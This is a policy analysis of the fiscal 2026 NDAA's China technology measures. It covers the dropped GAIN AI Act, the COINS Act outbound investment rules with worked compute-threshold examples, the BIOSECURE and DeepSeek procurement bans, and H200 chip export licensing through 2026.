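There is good evidence that the White House campaigned against the act. Axios and Bloomberg both reported it from several sources, and Axios's prediction that the act had little chance came true two weeks later. It is less clear that the campaign was decisive, because no negotiator has explained on the record why the act was removed. Banks has not clarified this either. In remarks published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) in March, he praised the White House for understanding the AI race "more than ever before".

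Negotiators also dropped a proposal to override state AI laws. Trump supported the proposal, but many members of both parties opposed it, according to MeriTalk. Scalise said on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

The GAIN AI Act's removal fits the way these negotiations work. Several leaders must each consent to a provision, so blocking one is much easier than adding one. The White House needed to persuade only one or two of them to oppose the act.

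It is much less clear which leader refused. The two Senate negotiators, Wicker and Reed, had both supported the act in September, so the refusal most likely came from the House or from party leaders, though either senator could have given up the act in exchange for something else. Scalise is the only House leader Axios named as receiving a call, and Axios relied on unnamed sources. His public comment about the "best place" was about state AI laws, not chips. Huang's appearance outside Johnson's office doesn't show what Johnson thought either.

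The committees that oversee export controls could also have objected to Armed Services legislating on their subject. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired House Foreign Affairs, evidently did not oppose Congress restricting chip sales. The day after Trump signed the defense bill, Mast introduced his own bill to give Congress a say over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). But he might have preferred to write the law in his own committee. A letter from him or the Senate Banking chair withholding consent would make jurisdiction a much stronger explanation, but no such letter has come to light.

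The White House most likely persuaded House leaders to leave the act out, which they already had procedural reasons to do. Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered less as a separate cause.

Sacks had his own reasons for wanting American chips in China, and the administration had turned Huang down on the Xi meeting, so it was not simply doing what Nvidia asked. Nvidia's access to the president may have strengthened a view the White House already held.

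## The outbound investment law that passed

Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill but kept another China measure, which limits American investment in Chinese technology companies. It became Title LXXXV of the law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025, or COINS Act. The Treasury Department already ran such a program under an executive order from President Biden. The act put the program into statute for seven years and let Treasury expand it.

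### What investment rules do that export controls don't

Export controls cover goods, software and technical know-how. BIS can stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to Shanghai, but it generally can't stop an American venture fund from buying a 10% stake in a Chinese company that designs a rival chip, as long as the fund transfers no controlled technology. Outbound investment rules cover that purchase.

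China has plenty of its own money, and a state bank in Beijing can replace American cash more easily than the help that comes with it, so the case for these rules depends heavily on that help. Biden's order described "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investments and help companies succeed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule. For example, a well-known fund might help a startup recruit engineers and find customers, and its name might attract other investors.

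Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules ban an outbound deal, require them to report it to Treasury, or do neither. The government approves some foreign purchases of American companies in advance, but it doesn't do this for outbound deals.

The existing Treasury rules ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that design chips at or above the limits in export-control category 3A090.a, according to a table by the law firm Pillsbury. Those limits include the TPP threshold of 4,800. But the government can let Nvidia sell H200s to a Chinese AI developer while forbidding Americans to own part of that developer.

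### From executive order to statute

Some members of Congress have tried to address American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. One House bill, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023, would have created a committee to review certain investments and regulate or prohibit them (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In July 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a milder proposal to that year's defense bill. The proposal would only have required investors to notify Treasury, and the final law left it out.

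Biden issued an order on outbound investment without Congress on August 9, 2023. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Treasury published the regulations in November 2024, and they took effect on January 2, 2025. They cover investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. In the program's first 21 months, Treasury received about 100 notifications from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

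Congressional leaders tried again in December 2024 by putting investment limits in a spending bill, but they dropped the limits after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. Once in office, Trump could have ended the program by revoking Biden's order. He kept it, and his February 2025 investment policy directed Treasury to consider extending it to biotechnology, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Congress and the White House therefore had roughly similar aims on investment in 2025, unlike on chip sales.

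The Senate's defense bill that year included Senator Cornyn's FIGHT China Act, short for Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China. Press accounts have called the law that passed both the FIGHT China Act and the COINS Act. COINS is correct, because the enacted title is headed "Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security", a name taken from a House bill by Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican.

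A separate Senate bill, the *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2025), has the same name as the law. Warren, Alaska Republican Dan Sullivan and other senators introduced it on December 17, the day the Senate passed the defense bill, and it went to the Banking Committee.

### Who has to comply, and which countries and technologies count

The main investment provisions are in section 8521, which adds a title to the Defense Production Act of 1950. They apply to "United States persons", which the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) defines to include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. The rules also cover deals by foreign companies that Americans control. Even if no American controls a foreign company, an American executive there can fall under the law by knowingly directing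 a deal that the law would cover if an American made it.

Knowledge includes having "reason to know" a fact, so an investor can't avoid the rules by not asking questions.

| | Treasury rules in force since January 2025 | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro |
| Technologies | Semiconductors (including supercomputers), quantum technology, AI | Adds hypersonic systems, and lists high-performance computing as its own category |
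| Companies based outside those countries | Include companies that depend on covered Chinese businesses for more than half of their revenue, profit or spending | Include companies at least half owned by, or under the "direction or control" of, people or entities tied to a listed country |
| Small deals | No general exemption | Exempt, below an amount Treasury sets |
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute, until December 18, 2032 |

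White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* points out that existing sanctions already restrict most business with the added countries, so adding them matters less than it seems. The Venezuela entry was soon out of date. American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, two weeks after Trump signed the law, and Treasury's later proposal leaves Venezuela off its list of countries.

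Hypersonic systems, which travel at five times the speed of sound or faster, are the only completely new technology. The existing rules already ban investing in Chinese companies that develop or produce large supercomputers, according to Pillsbury's table of those rules, though Pillsbury also describes high-performance computing as new. The new high-performance computing category gives Treasury a clearer basis for covering more of that field.

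The change in the third row could matter more for AI. Chinese founders can move a startup's headquarters to Singapore and still run the company. The new test lets Treasury consider who directs a company as well as where it is registered, although Congress left Treasury to define "direction" and "control".

### What the act bans and what it only makes investors report

The act divides sensitive technology into "prohibited" and "notifiable" categories, but deals in prohibited technology are not automatically banned. Treasury "may" prohibit them, and it must require investors to report any deal in either category that it has not banned. If Treasury banned nothing, an American could buy part of a Chinese hypersonics company, unless another law prevented it, but would have to report the purchase within 30 days after completing it.

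The prohibited and notifiable technology lists are identical except that the prohibited list covers only "advanced" semiconductor technology, while the notifiable list covers semiconductor technology in general. AI systems are on both lists, and the act sets no threshold for deciding which systems belong on which list.

The covered deals include:

- buying shares, or rights that can turn into shares
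- making a loan that comes with a share of profits, a board seat or similar rights
- forming a joint venture that will work on a covered technology
- buying or building a facility that will put a Chinese company into one of these technologies
- investing as a limited partner in a foreign fund that is likely to buy into such companies. Limited partners supply money to a fund but don't manage it.

Treasury can add other kinds of deals if they contribute to a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It must first consult the relevant committees of Congress and take public comments. It can add technologies by the same process.

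Congress therefore left the most important decisions to Treasury, including whether to ban any investments, where to set the technical limits, how small a deal must be to be exempt, and what counts as control of a company. According to the law firm Steptoe, the law's purpose was largely to give the program its own statutory basis so that it no longer depended entirely on an executive order. A future president would need Congress to abolish the reporting requirement before 2032, but a future Treasury Secretary could narrow the bans by issuing new regulations.

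Treasury resolves conflicts between the act and the old rules by regulation, according to the law firm Covington. Congress also told Treasury that it "should" choose the least burdensome option that achieves its goals, to the extent practicable. This is guidance rather than a strict limit, and Treasury's October 2026 proposal was a test of how far it constrains the department.

### The exceptions

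The biggest exception is for publicly traded securities. Americans can buy shares in a Chinese AI company on any stock exchange, including Hong Kong's, without notifying Treasury. They can also buy mutual funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission that hold such shares. The old rules had a similar exception, but only for investors who got no rights beyond the normal protections for minority shareholders. The act doesn't state this condition, but it lets Treasury shape the exceptions by regulation.

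A limited partner in a fund is exempt if its commitment is below an amount Treasury sets, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the partner's money for a covered deal. A pension fund can therefore invest in an Asian venture fund that buys Chinese AI startups if the manager agrees to keep the pension fund's money out of those purchases.

Other exceptions protect ordinary business. Banks can lend and process payments, and companies can buy raw materials. An American parent can keep funding its Chinese subsidiary's existing operations. Investors may also buy out a Chinese owner's entire stake in a company outside the listed countries, since this reduces Chinese ownership.

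Two of the changes loosened the old program. The COINS Act added a general exemption for small deals and another for shares that an investment bank buys briefly in order to sell them to the public. Wall Street banks could use the second exemption in Chinese stock offerings.

### Penalties and the separate sanctions powers

Treasury can impose civil penalties up to the maximum under IEEPA, which is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal $20 million investment could lead to a $40 million fine. Treasury can also make the investor sell its stake. It has the burden of proving a violation, and its regulations must take into account whether an investor who made a banned deal reported it voluntarily.

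The act gives the president separate sanctions powers that apply only to Chinese targets. According to the U.S. Congress's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* (2025), the president may forbid Americans to invest in or buy "significant amounts" of the shares or debt of a company that has knowingly carried out significant operations in China's defense or surveillance technology sector.

These sanctions could cover publicly traded shares, which the main investment rules do not cover. Violating the sanctions could also lead to criminal prosecution, while the penalties in the main rules are civil.

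The government already had a tool much like this in Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Americans may not trade the securities of companies on that list. The new sanctions are optional, but the president must report to Congress by December 18, 2026, on whether any company on the list also qualifies for them. A second report, due a year later and every two years after that, must state whether companies on several other government lists belong on the Treasury one.

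### When an AI model is covered under the existing rules

Until Treasury finishes its new regulations, Americans' AI investments are subject to the rules from January 2025. Under those rules, whether an investment is allowed depends on what the Chinese company's AI system is for and how much computing went into training it.

| AI system the company develops | Investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for, or meant for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Prohibited |
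| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, among other purposes | Must be reported |
| Meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Must be reported |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must be reported |
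| None of the above | Unrestricted |

An "operation" here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Researchers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to learn from it.

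DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the level at which the rules ban an investment, so one of China's best-known AI models fell into the reporting category, unless its intended use put it in a stricter one. A company that trained efficiently could build a very capable model below the threshold, which was meant to separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

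The chips at issue in the export control debate can also reach the threshold easily. Running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

### An American fund and a Beijing startup

Suppose a San Francisco venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a Beijing startup that makes an AI coding assistant. The startup trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It has no military or intelligence customers and doesn't intend to take any.

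Under the existing rules, the fund can make the investment, but it has to investigate first and notify Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes. Under the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), officials judging the fund's investigation would consider the questions it asked, the promises it tried to get in the contract, and the public information it checked. A startup's refusal to disclose how much computing it had used would be a warning sign. A fund that invested without a diligent inquiry could be liable for what it should have found out.

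A year later, the startup has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The fund can't buy more shares, but it can keep its original stake, because whether the rules allowed that purchase depends on what the fund knew or should have known at the time.

The COINS Act did not immediately change any of this. Its effect on the fund depends on Treasury, which could keep the thresholds and still require only a report for the first purchase, or could ban that purchase, as it proposed in October 2026.

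| Startup's largest model | Existing rules | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10²¹ operations) | Unrestricted | Prohibited |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens (4.2 × 10²⁴) | Must be reported | Prohibited |
| 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens (2.4 × 10²⁵) | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fund could wait until the startup listed in Hong Kong and then buy its shares on the exchange. It would probably not get a board seat or much say in how the startup was run, so it would have less opportunity to provide the kind of help the rules are meant to prevent.

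The case would be harder if the startup moved to Singapore. The American firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its legal home there. Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). Under the October proposal, a startup would count as Chinese, wherever it was registered, if a Chinese citizen could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China.

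### How far the new regulations had got by December 2026

Congress gave Treasury 450 days from December 18, 2025, until March 13, 2027, to issue the reporting requirements. The deadline applies only to those requirements, because the act lets Treasury issue bans but doesn't require them. Law firms generally describe it more broadly, as the deadline for the final regulations. The existing rules stay in force until the new ones replace them.

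Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, ten months into its fifteen-month deadline. The comment period runs until December 7, so there was no final rule as of December 5. After comments close, Treasury will have about three months to read them and finish the regulations. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process" in the Associated Press story *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

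The proposal goes well beyond what Congress required. Its most important change would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.) It would remove the computing thresholds, which Rhodium Group attributes to the technology moving too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The DeepSeek calculation supports that view.

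Treasury also used its power to add technologies to cover biotechnology. Its proposal would ban investment in much of the Chinese industry, including companies that use biological systems to produce drugs or biofuels and companies that make brain-computer interfaces. Rhodium had expected Treasury to first make investors report most biotechnology deals, so it could learn about the risks before banning anything. Under the proposal, American drugmakers could still license medicines from Chinese companies, according to *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026).

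For the chip industry, the changes would bar Americans from investing in Chinese development of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS already restricts, and in optical components for AI data centers. Investors would have to report deals with Chinese companies that test and assemble chips or make any chip the bans don't cover, including older types.

A deal that normally needed only a report would become illegal if the company or one of its affiliates appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. American executives at foreign companies would personally have to notify Treasury about reportable deals they knowingly directed. The existing rules only bar them from directing banned deals.

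The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000, a clear concession to investors. It is also not retroactive, so the San Francisco fund could keep a stake it bought and reported before the new rules took effect.

China's Commerce Ministry expressed "grave concern" and called the proposal discriminatory. In Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the rules ran counter to the consensus between the two countries' leaders and reserved the right to respond. The administration had opposed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, when it was also trying to protect a truce with China. On investment, it accepted friction with China and proposed stricter rules than Congress had asked for.

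### Is the law too weak or too broad?

The law does less to keep American retirees' money out of China than Moolenaar suggested. According to the research company Kharon, he said that this money had been used to build up China's military and economy, and that the law would "help bring that to an end". Most retirees who own part of a Chinese company do so through index funds or other publicly traded investments, which the main rules exempt. Only the optional sanctions could stop those purchases. The law has more effect on pension funds that invest through private funds, but they can use the exemption for limited partners.

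Exempting public shares is defensible because when an American buys stock from another investor on an exchange, the Chinese company gets none of the money, and small shareholders rarely advise it. That argument is weaker for an initial public offering, where the company does get the money, and the exemption for underwriting makes such offerings easier. If the aim is to keep American money away from Chinese AI companies, this is the largest gap in the law.

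The law is also weak because it lets Treasury decide whether to ban anything. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, nevertheless listed the COINS Act among 18 important wins in the defense bill. The October proposal suggests that the group's confidence was justified, at least under this Treasury Secretary. But a later Secretary could remove any ban, so investors deciding whether to open an office in Beijing may expect the rules to change.

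It is hard to tell how much investment the program has stopped. The 100 or so notifications don't include deals that investors abandoned because the rules banned them, or deals they failed to report. Treasury wrote that it was watching for unreported deals, and the act requires it to set up a formal process for finding them.

The opposite complaint, that the rules are too broad, applies mostly to Treasury's proposal. Rhodium reads the proposal's definition of an AI system as covering anything that runs on a model, from software agents to industrial robots and self-driving cars. Many ordinary companies now build such software. A Chinese grocery chain that built its own demand-forecasting program might count as an AI developer, and it is hard to see how an American stake in it would threaten national security.

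The existing rules already define an AI system almost this broadly, but their thresholds and intended uses keep most harmless systems outside the program. Without those limits, the definition alone would determine which investments Americans could make. Treasury could fix much of this in the final rule by exempting companies that use AI only in their own business, or by requiring investments in small models to be reported instead of banning them. A complete ban would spare funds from having to find out how much computing a startup had used, but it would also block investments that posed little risk, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's instruction to choose the least burdensome option.

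Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, defended the proposal to the Associated Press, saying capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". His argument is plausible for a startup that needs an experienced investor, but less so for a large Chinese company that can raise money at home.

Money is also much easier to replace than Nvidia's chips, which have few good substitutes. If American funds can't invest in a Chinese AI startup, funds from Europe or the Gulf may take their place, and American investors would then lose the returns without slowing the startup much. Rhodium reports a similar worry that European drug companies could keep investing in Chinese biotechnology while American ones couldn't. Rhodium expects the administration to press trading partners to adopt matching rules. The COINS Act encourages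 Treasury to work with allies on this, but allies don't have to agree.

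## Other China technology measures in the final law

Apart from the COINS Act, which regulates private investment, the main measures on Chinese technology in the fiscal 2026 NDAA mostly regulate what federal agencies and their contractors may buy and which researchers the Pentagon may fund. These measures cover Chinese biotechnology companies, DeepSeek's AI models and batteries with Chinese materials, and none of them affects what Nvidia can sell in China.

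### Biotechnology companies

Section 851 comes from the BIOSECURE Act, a proposal to keep federal money away from Chinese biotechnology companies. The 2024 version, which Congress did not pass, named five of them, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics do research and manufacturing for drug companies, while BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics work in DNA sequencing. The enacted version names no companies and leaves officials to decide which ones it covers.

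Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, proposed adding a version of the ban to Wicker's manager's amendment on October 9, 2025, and the Senate agreed by voice vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3841 to Senate Amendment 3748* (2025). Like the GAIN AI Act, it went into the final negotiations without a separate roll call vote, but the negotiators kept the ban.

Section 851 forbids federal agencies to buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". Agencies also may not contract with anyone who would use such a company's products to carry out the contract, and recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend the money on them. The ban covers DNA sequencers, other laboratory machines and their software, as well as services such as data storage, disease detection and genealogy tests. Counsel Stack's *Protests* reproduces the full text, which the US Code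 prints as a note to an unrelated law on contract protests.

For contractors, the ban applies only to work on the federal contract. A drug company could use a listed Chinese manufacturer for medicines it sells privately, as long as it used an unlisted one for its federal work. The ban is narrower than section 889 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, under which a company can lose federal contracts for relying on Huawei equipment anywhere in its business.

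Congress also protected drug coverage under Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. Medicaid normally pays for a company's drugs only if the company has a discount agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs. If section 851 prevents a company from signing that agreement, Medicaid can still cover its drugs as long as the company offered to comply with the discount rules.

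### How a biotechnology company gets on the list

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish the first list by December 18, 2026, working from names suggested by the Defense Department. A company qualifies in one of three ways:

- It is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and has any involvement in biotechnology equipment or services.
- OMB finds that it works in biotechnology, that a foreign adversary's government controls it or that it acts for that government, and that it threatens national security. The threat must come from ties to the adversary's military, police or intelligence services, from giving that government genetic or similar biological data, or from collecting such data from people without their consent.
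- It is the parent, subsidiary or successor of a company of concern, and OMB finds that it too has the government ties and poses the threat.

The 1260H route is much easier for the government because OMB doesn't have to find that the company mishandled anyone's data. BGI Group and MGI Tech were on the 1260H list in December 2025, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025). Officials had by then recommended adding one more of the five companies, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Removing the names from the bill therefore made less difference than it might seem. It also made the ban easier to extend, since the Pentagon updates the 1260H list without asking Congress.

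A company that OMB lists based on its own findings gets a notice with the reasons and has 90 days to reply. OMB can't make the designation public until it has reviewed the reply. To give companies the full 90 days before the December 18 deadline, OMB would have had to send notices by September 19, 2026, so some companies may learn of their designation months before their customers do. The law doesn't require this notice for companies on the 1260H list, but any listed company can ask OMB for removal, and OMB must answer within 90 days.

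### When the biotechnology ban begins

Publishing the list doesn't start the ban. OMB must first write guidance, and the council that maintains the government's main purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, must then revise them. If everyone meets the deadlines but uses all the time allowed, the schedule is:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes the first list | December 18, 2026 |
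| OMB issues guidance, up to 180 days later | June 16, 2027 |
| The council revises the purchasing rules, up to a year later | June 16, 2028 |
| The ban begins for companies on the 1260H list, 60 days later | August 15, 2028 |
| The ban begins for other listed companies, 90 days after the revision | September 14, 2028 |

Contractors can keep using services under older agreements for five years after the revision that identifies the company. Suppose an American drug company signs a ten-year agreement in 2027 with a Chinese manufacturer that OMB later lists. On the schedule above, it could use that manufacturer for federal work until June 2033. A competitor that signed the same agreement in 2029 couldn't use the manufacturer for federal work. Drug companies therefore have a reason to sign long agreements before the ban begins, although Congress wanted the opposite.

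Universities and other grant recipients may have less protection than contractors. A contractor can keep using a machine it acquired before the ban, but the grant rule forbids spending grant money to "procure, obtain, or use" a listed company's equipment, with no exception for equipment the recipient already owns. The five-year allowance doesn't apply to the grant rule either. If the rule is read literally, a university with an older MGI sequencer might have to find other money to run it, though OMB's guidance could settle the question.

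An agency can waive the ban case by case with OMB's approval, for up to 365 days plus one extension of up to 180 days. The ban also has exceptions for intelligence work, health care for American personnel overseas, genetic data that is publicly or commercially available, and medical supplies bought in direct response to a declared public health emergency. Products that a listed company no longer makes are exempt too, so a Chinese owner could preserve a factory's federal business by selling the factory.

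The long delay makes sense for drug manufacturing, because a company that moves production to a new factory needs regulators to approve the change. It is harder to defend for sequencing and data storage. If the danger is that a company will give Americans' genetic data to the Chinese government, every year of delay lets it collect more, and nobody can take the data back. Congress asked the Director of National Intelligence to assess this risk by September 14, 2026, and to report the results to it within another 30 days.

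### DeepSeek and other Chinese AI

Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. Contractors had to stop using it in their defense work by the same date. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

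The law does not automatically ban other Chinese AI, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. The Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI that he judged a security risk, if its maker was based in China or another covered nation, was on certain government lists, or was under unresolved foreign control. If he issues the guidance, contractors must also stop using that AI for defense work.

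The enacted text initially bans only AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and its affiliates. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea matter for deciding which companies the Secretary may add. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban more broadly than the text supports, as covering AI from those four countries as well as from DeepSeek and High Flyer.

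DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. A contractor that runs one on its own servers in the United States may keep its data out of China, but it still doesn't satisfy the law because it is using AI that DeepSeek developed.

The ban is harder to apply to an American company that retrains a DeepSeek model and sells it under another name. The ban extends to "successor" AI, but the law doesn't define the term, and the company could argue that it developed the new model itself. Freshfields warns that contractors will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. A defense supplier whose programmers use a coding assistant may therefore have to ask the vendor which model the assistant runs on.

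The Secretary can waive the ban for scientific research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or mission-critical functions, but must take steps to reduce the risk. Without the testing waiver, the Pentagon would have trouble studying the models it is worried about.

Section 6604, which deals separately with the intelligence agencies, gave the Director of National Intelligence until February 16, 2026, to write standards for removing DeepSeek from their national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The section covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. This wording clearly covers the chatbot app, but it may not cover a DeepSeek model that an agency downloads and runs itself. The standards must include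 exceptions for research and national security purposes.

Both sections are meant to protect American government systems, not to slow DeepSeek down. The Pentagon was not an important customer for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its models away. Access to Nvidia chips matters far more to the company, and neither section affects that access.

### Batteries, research grants and stolen AI

Section 842 requires the Defense Department to buy advanced batteries whose essential cell components and technology do not come from a "foreign entity of concern". Other federal laws use this term for companies that the Chinese government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, among others. The rule covers batteries inside weapons and other equipment as well as batteries bought separately, and it also applies to the companies that refine the materials. China dominates the refining of graphite and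 several other battery materials, so even a battery assembled in the United States could be ineligible.

The start dates in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on acquisition of advanced batteries* reflect the time needed to find other suppliers. The ban applies to new acquisition programs from January 1, 2028, to standard batteries from January 1, 2029, and to existing programs from January 30, 2031. It covers only contracts signed after December 18, 2025. The Pentagon had until June 16, 2026, to add the requirement to its purchasing regulations. The law allows exceptions, including one for some batteries assembled by a company outside the banned group.

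Section 215 continues a limit on research funding that was in the previous year's NDAA. According to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, it restricts funding if an individual receives support from an institution on the Pentagon's 1286 list. That list names foreign institutions, many of them Chinese, that the Pentagon considers a risk to the research it funds.

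Section 6601 directs the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments, according to Lawfare. This is relevant to the chip debate because a government that steals a trained model doesn't need the chips used to train it, although it still needs some to run it. The guidance doesn't oblige AI companies to improve their security. Section 1513, by contrast, orders security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts, and those standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

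### Export licensing and land near bases

The official record gives little evidence that the law broadly changed export control authorities, although one compliance firm has described it as strengthening them. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists the parts of the US Code that the law cites, and only two of them, sections 4801 and 4813 of Title 50, belong to ECRA, the 2018 export control law. Section 4801 contains definitions, and section 4813 covers several additional powers. Congress often cites section 4813 just to define a state sponsor of terrorism.

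The list includes none of ECRA's sections on licensing, penalties, enforcement or annual reports to Congress, which a bill amending them would normally cite. The law could still contain a smaller change, such as a one-time report, but a rewrite of BIS's powers is very unlikely. The list also has no sign of a substitute for the GAIN AI Act, so the administration kept its freedom to approve or refuse AI chip sales to China.

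The list includes the statute behind the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies. Since Congress expanded its powers in 2018, CFIUS has been able to review some foreign purchases of land near military bases. The citation is weak evidence that the new law changed those reviews, because the COINS Act belongs to the same parent statute, the Defense Production Act, and could easily explain the citation.

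The table gives the purchasing and funding restrictions. The dates for section 851 assume that agencies use all the time the law allows.

| Measure | Conduct it restricts | Effective date or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 851, biotechnology | Federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients buying or using listed companies' products in federally funded work | August 15, 2028, for companies on the 1260H list; September 14, 2028, for others |
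| Section 1532, DeepSeek and High Flyer | Using their AI on Pentagon systems or in defense contract work | January 17, 2026 |
| Section 1532, other Chinese AI | The same uses, if the Secretary issues guidance | No fixed date |
| Section 6604, DeepSeek application | Using it on intelligence agencies' national security systems | Removal standards due February 16, 2026 |
| Section 842, batteries | The Pentagon buying advanced batteries with components or technology from foreign entities of concern | January 1, 2028, for new programs; January 1, 2029, for standard batteries; January 30, 2031, for existing programs |
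| Section 215, research | Defense research funding for people supported by institutions on the 1286 list | Continues an existing limit |

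## Chip controls after the removal, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 8, 2025, the day after House leaders released a defense bill without the GAIN AI Act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the computing power of the H20, the chip that Congress and the administration had argued about all year. Over the next twelve months, members of both parties pushed three bills to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put all three in the next NDAA.

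### The terms of the H200 decision

Trump said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds, up from the 15% it had arranged for the H20. AMD could make similar sales. Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips or the generation after them.

The 25% share raised the same legal problems as the H20 deal. In January 2026, the administration addressed them with a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the new export rule required them to be tested in the United States before they went to China, so the government could collect its share when they entered the United States.

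That rule was *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which BIS published the same month. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both tests, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800. To get case-by-case review, an exporter had to show, among other things, that:

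- American customers had enough supply of the chip
- making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from Americans' orders for similar or better ones
- the computing power it shipped to China in that model would not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

The first two conditions closely resembled the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had just helped to defeat. But the rule gave Americans no right to buy the chips first, and BIS could decide what counted as enough supply and repeal the rule at any time.

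### Many approvals and few shipments

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. BIS approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell in the same 21 applications.

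That is still more than four times Kessler's maximum for Huawei's output in 2025, and about six times the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

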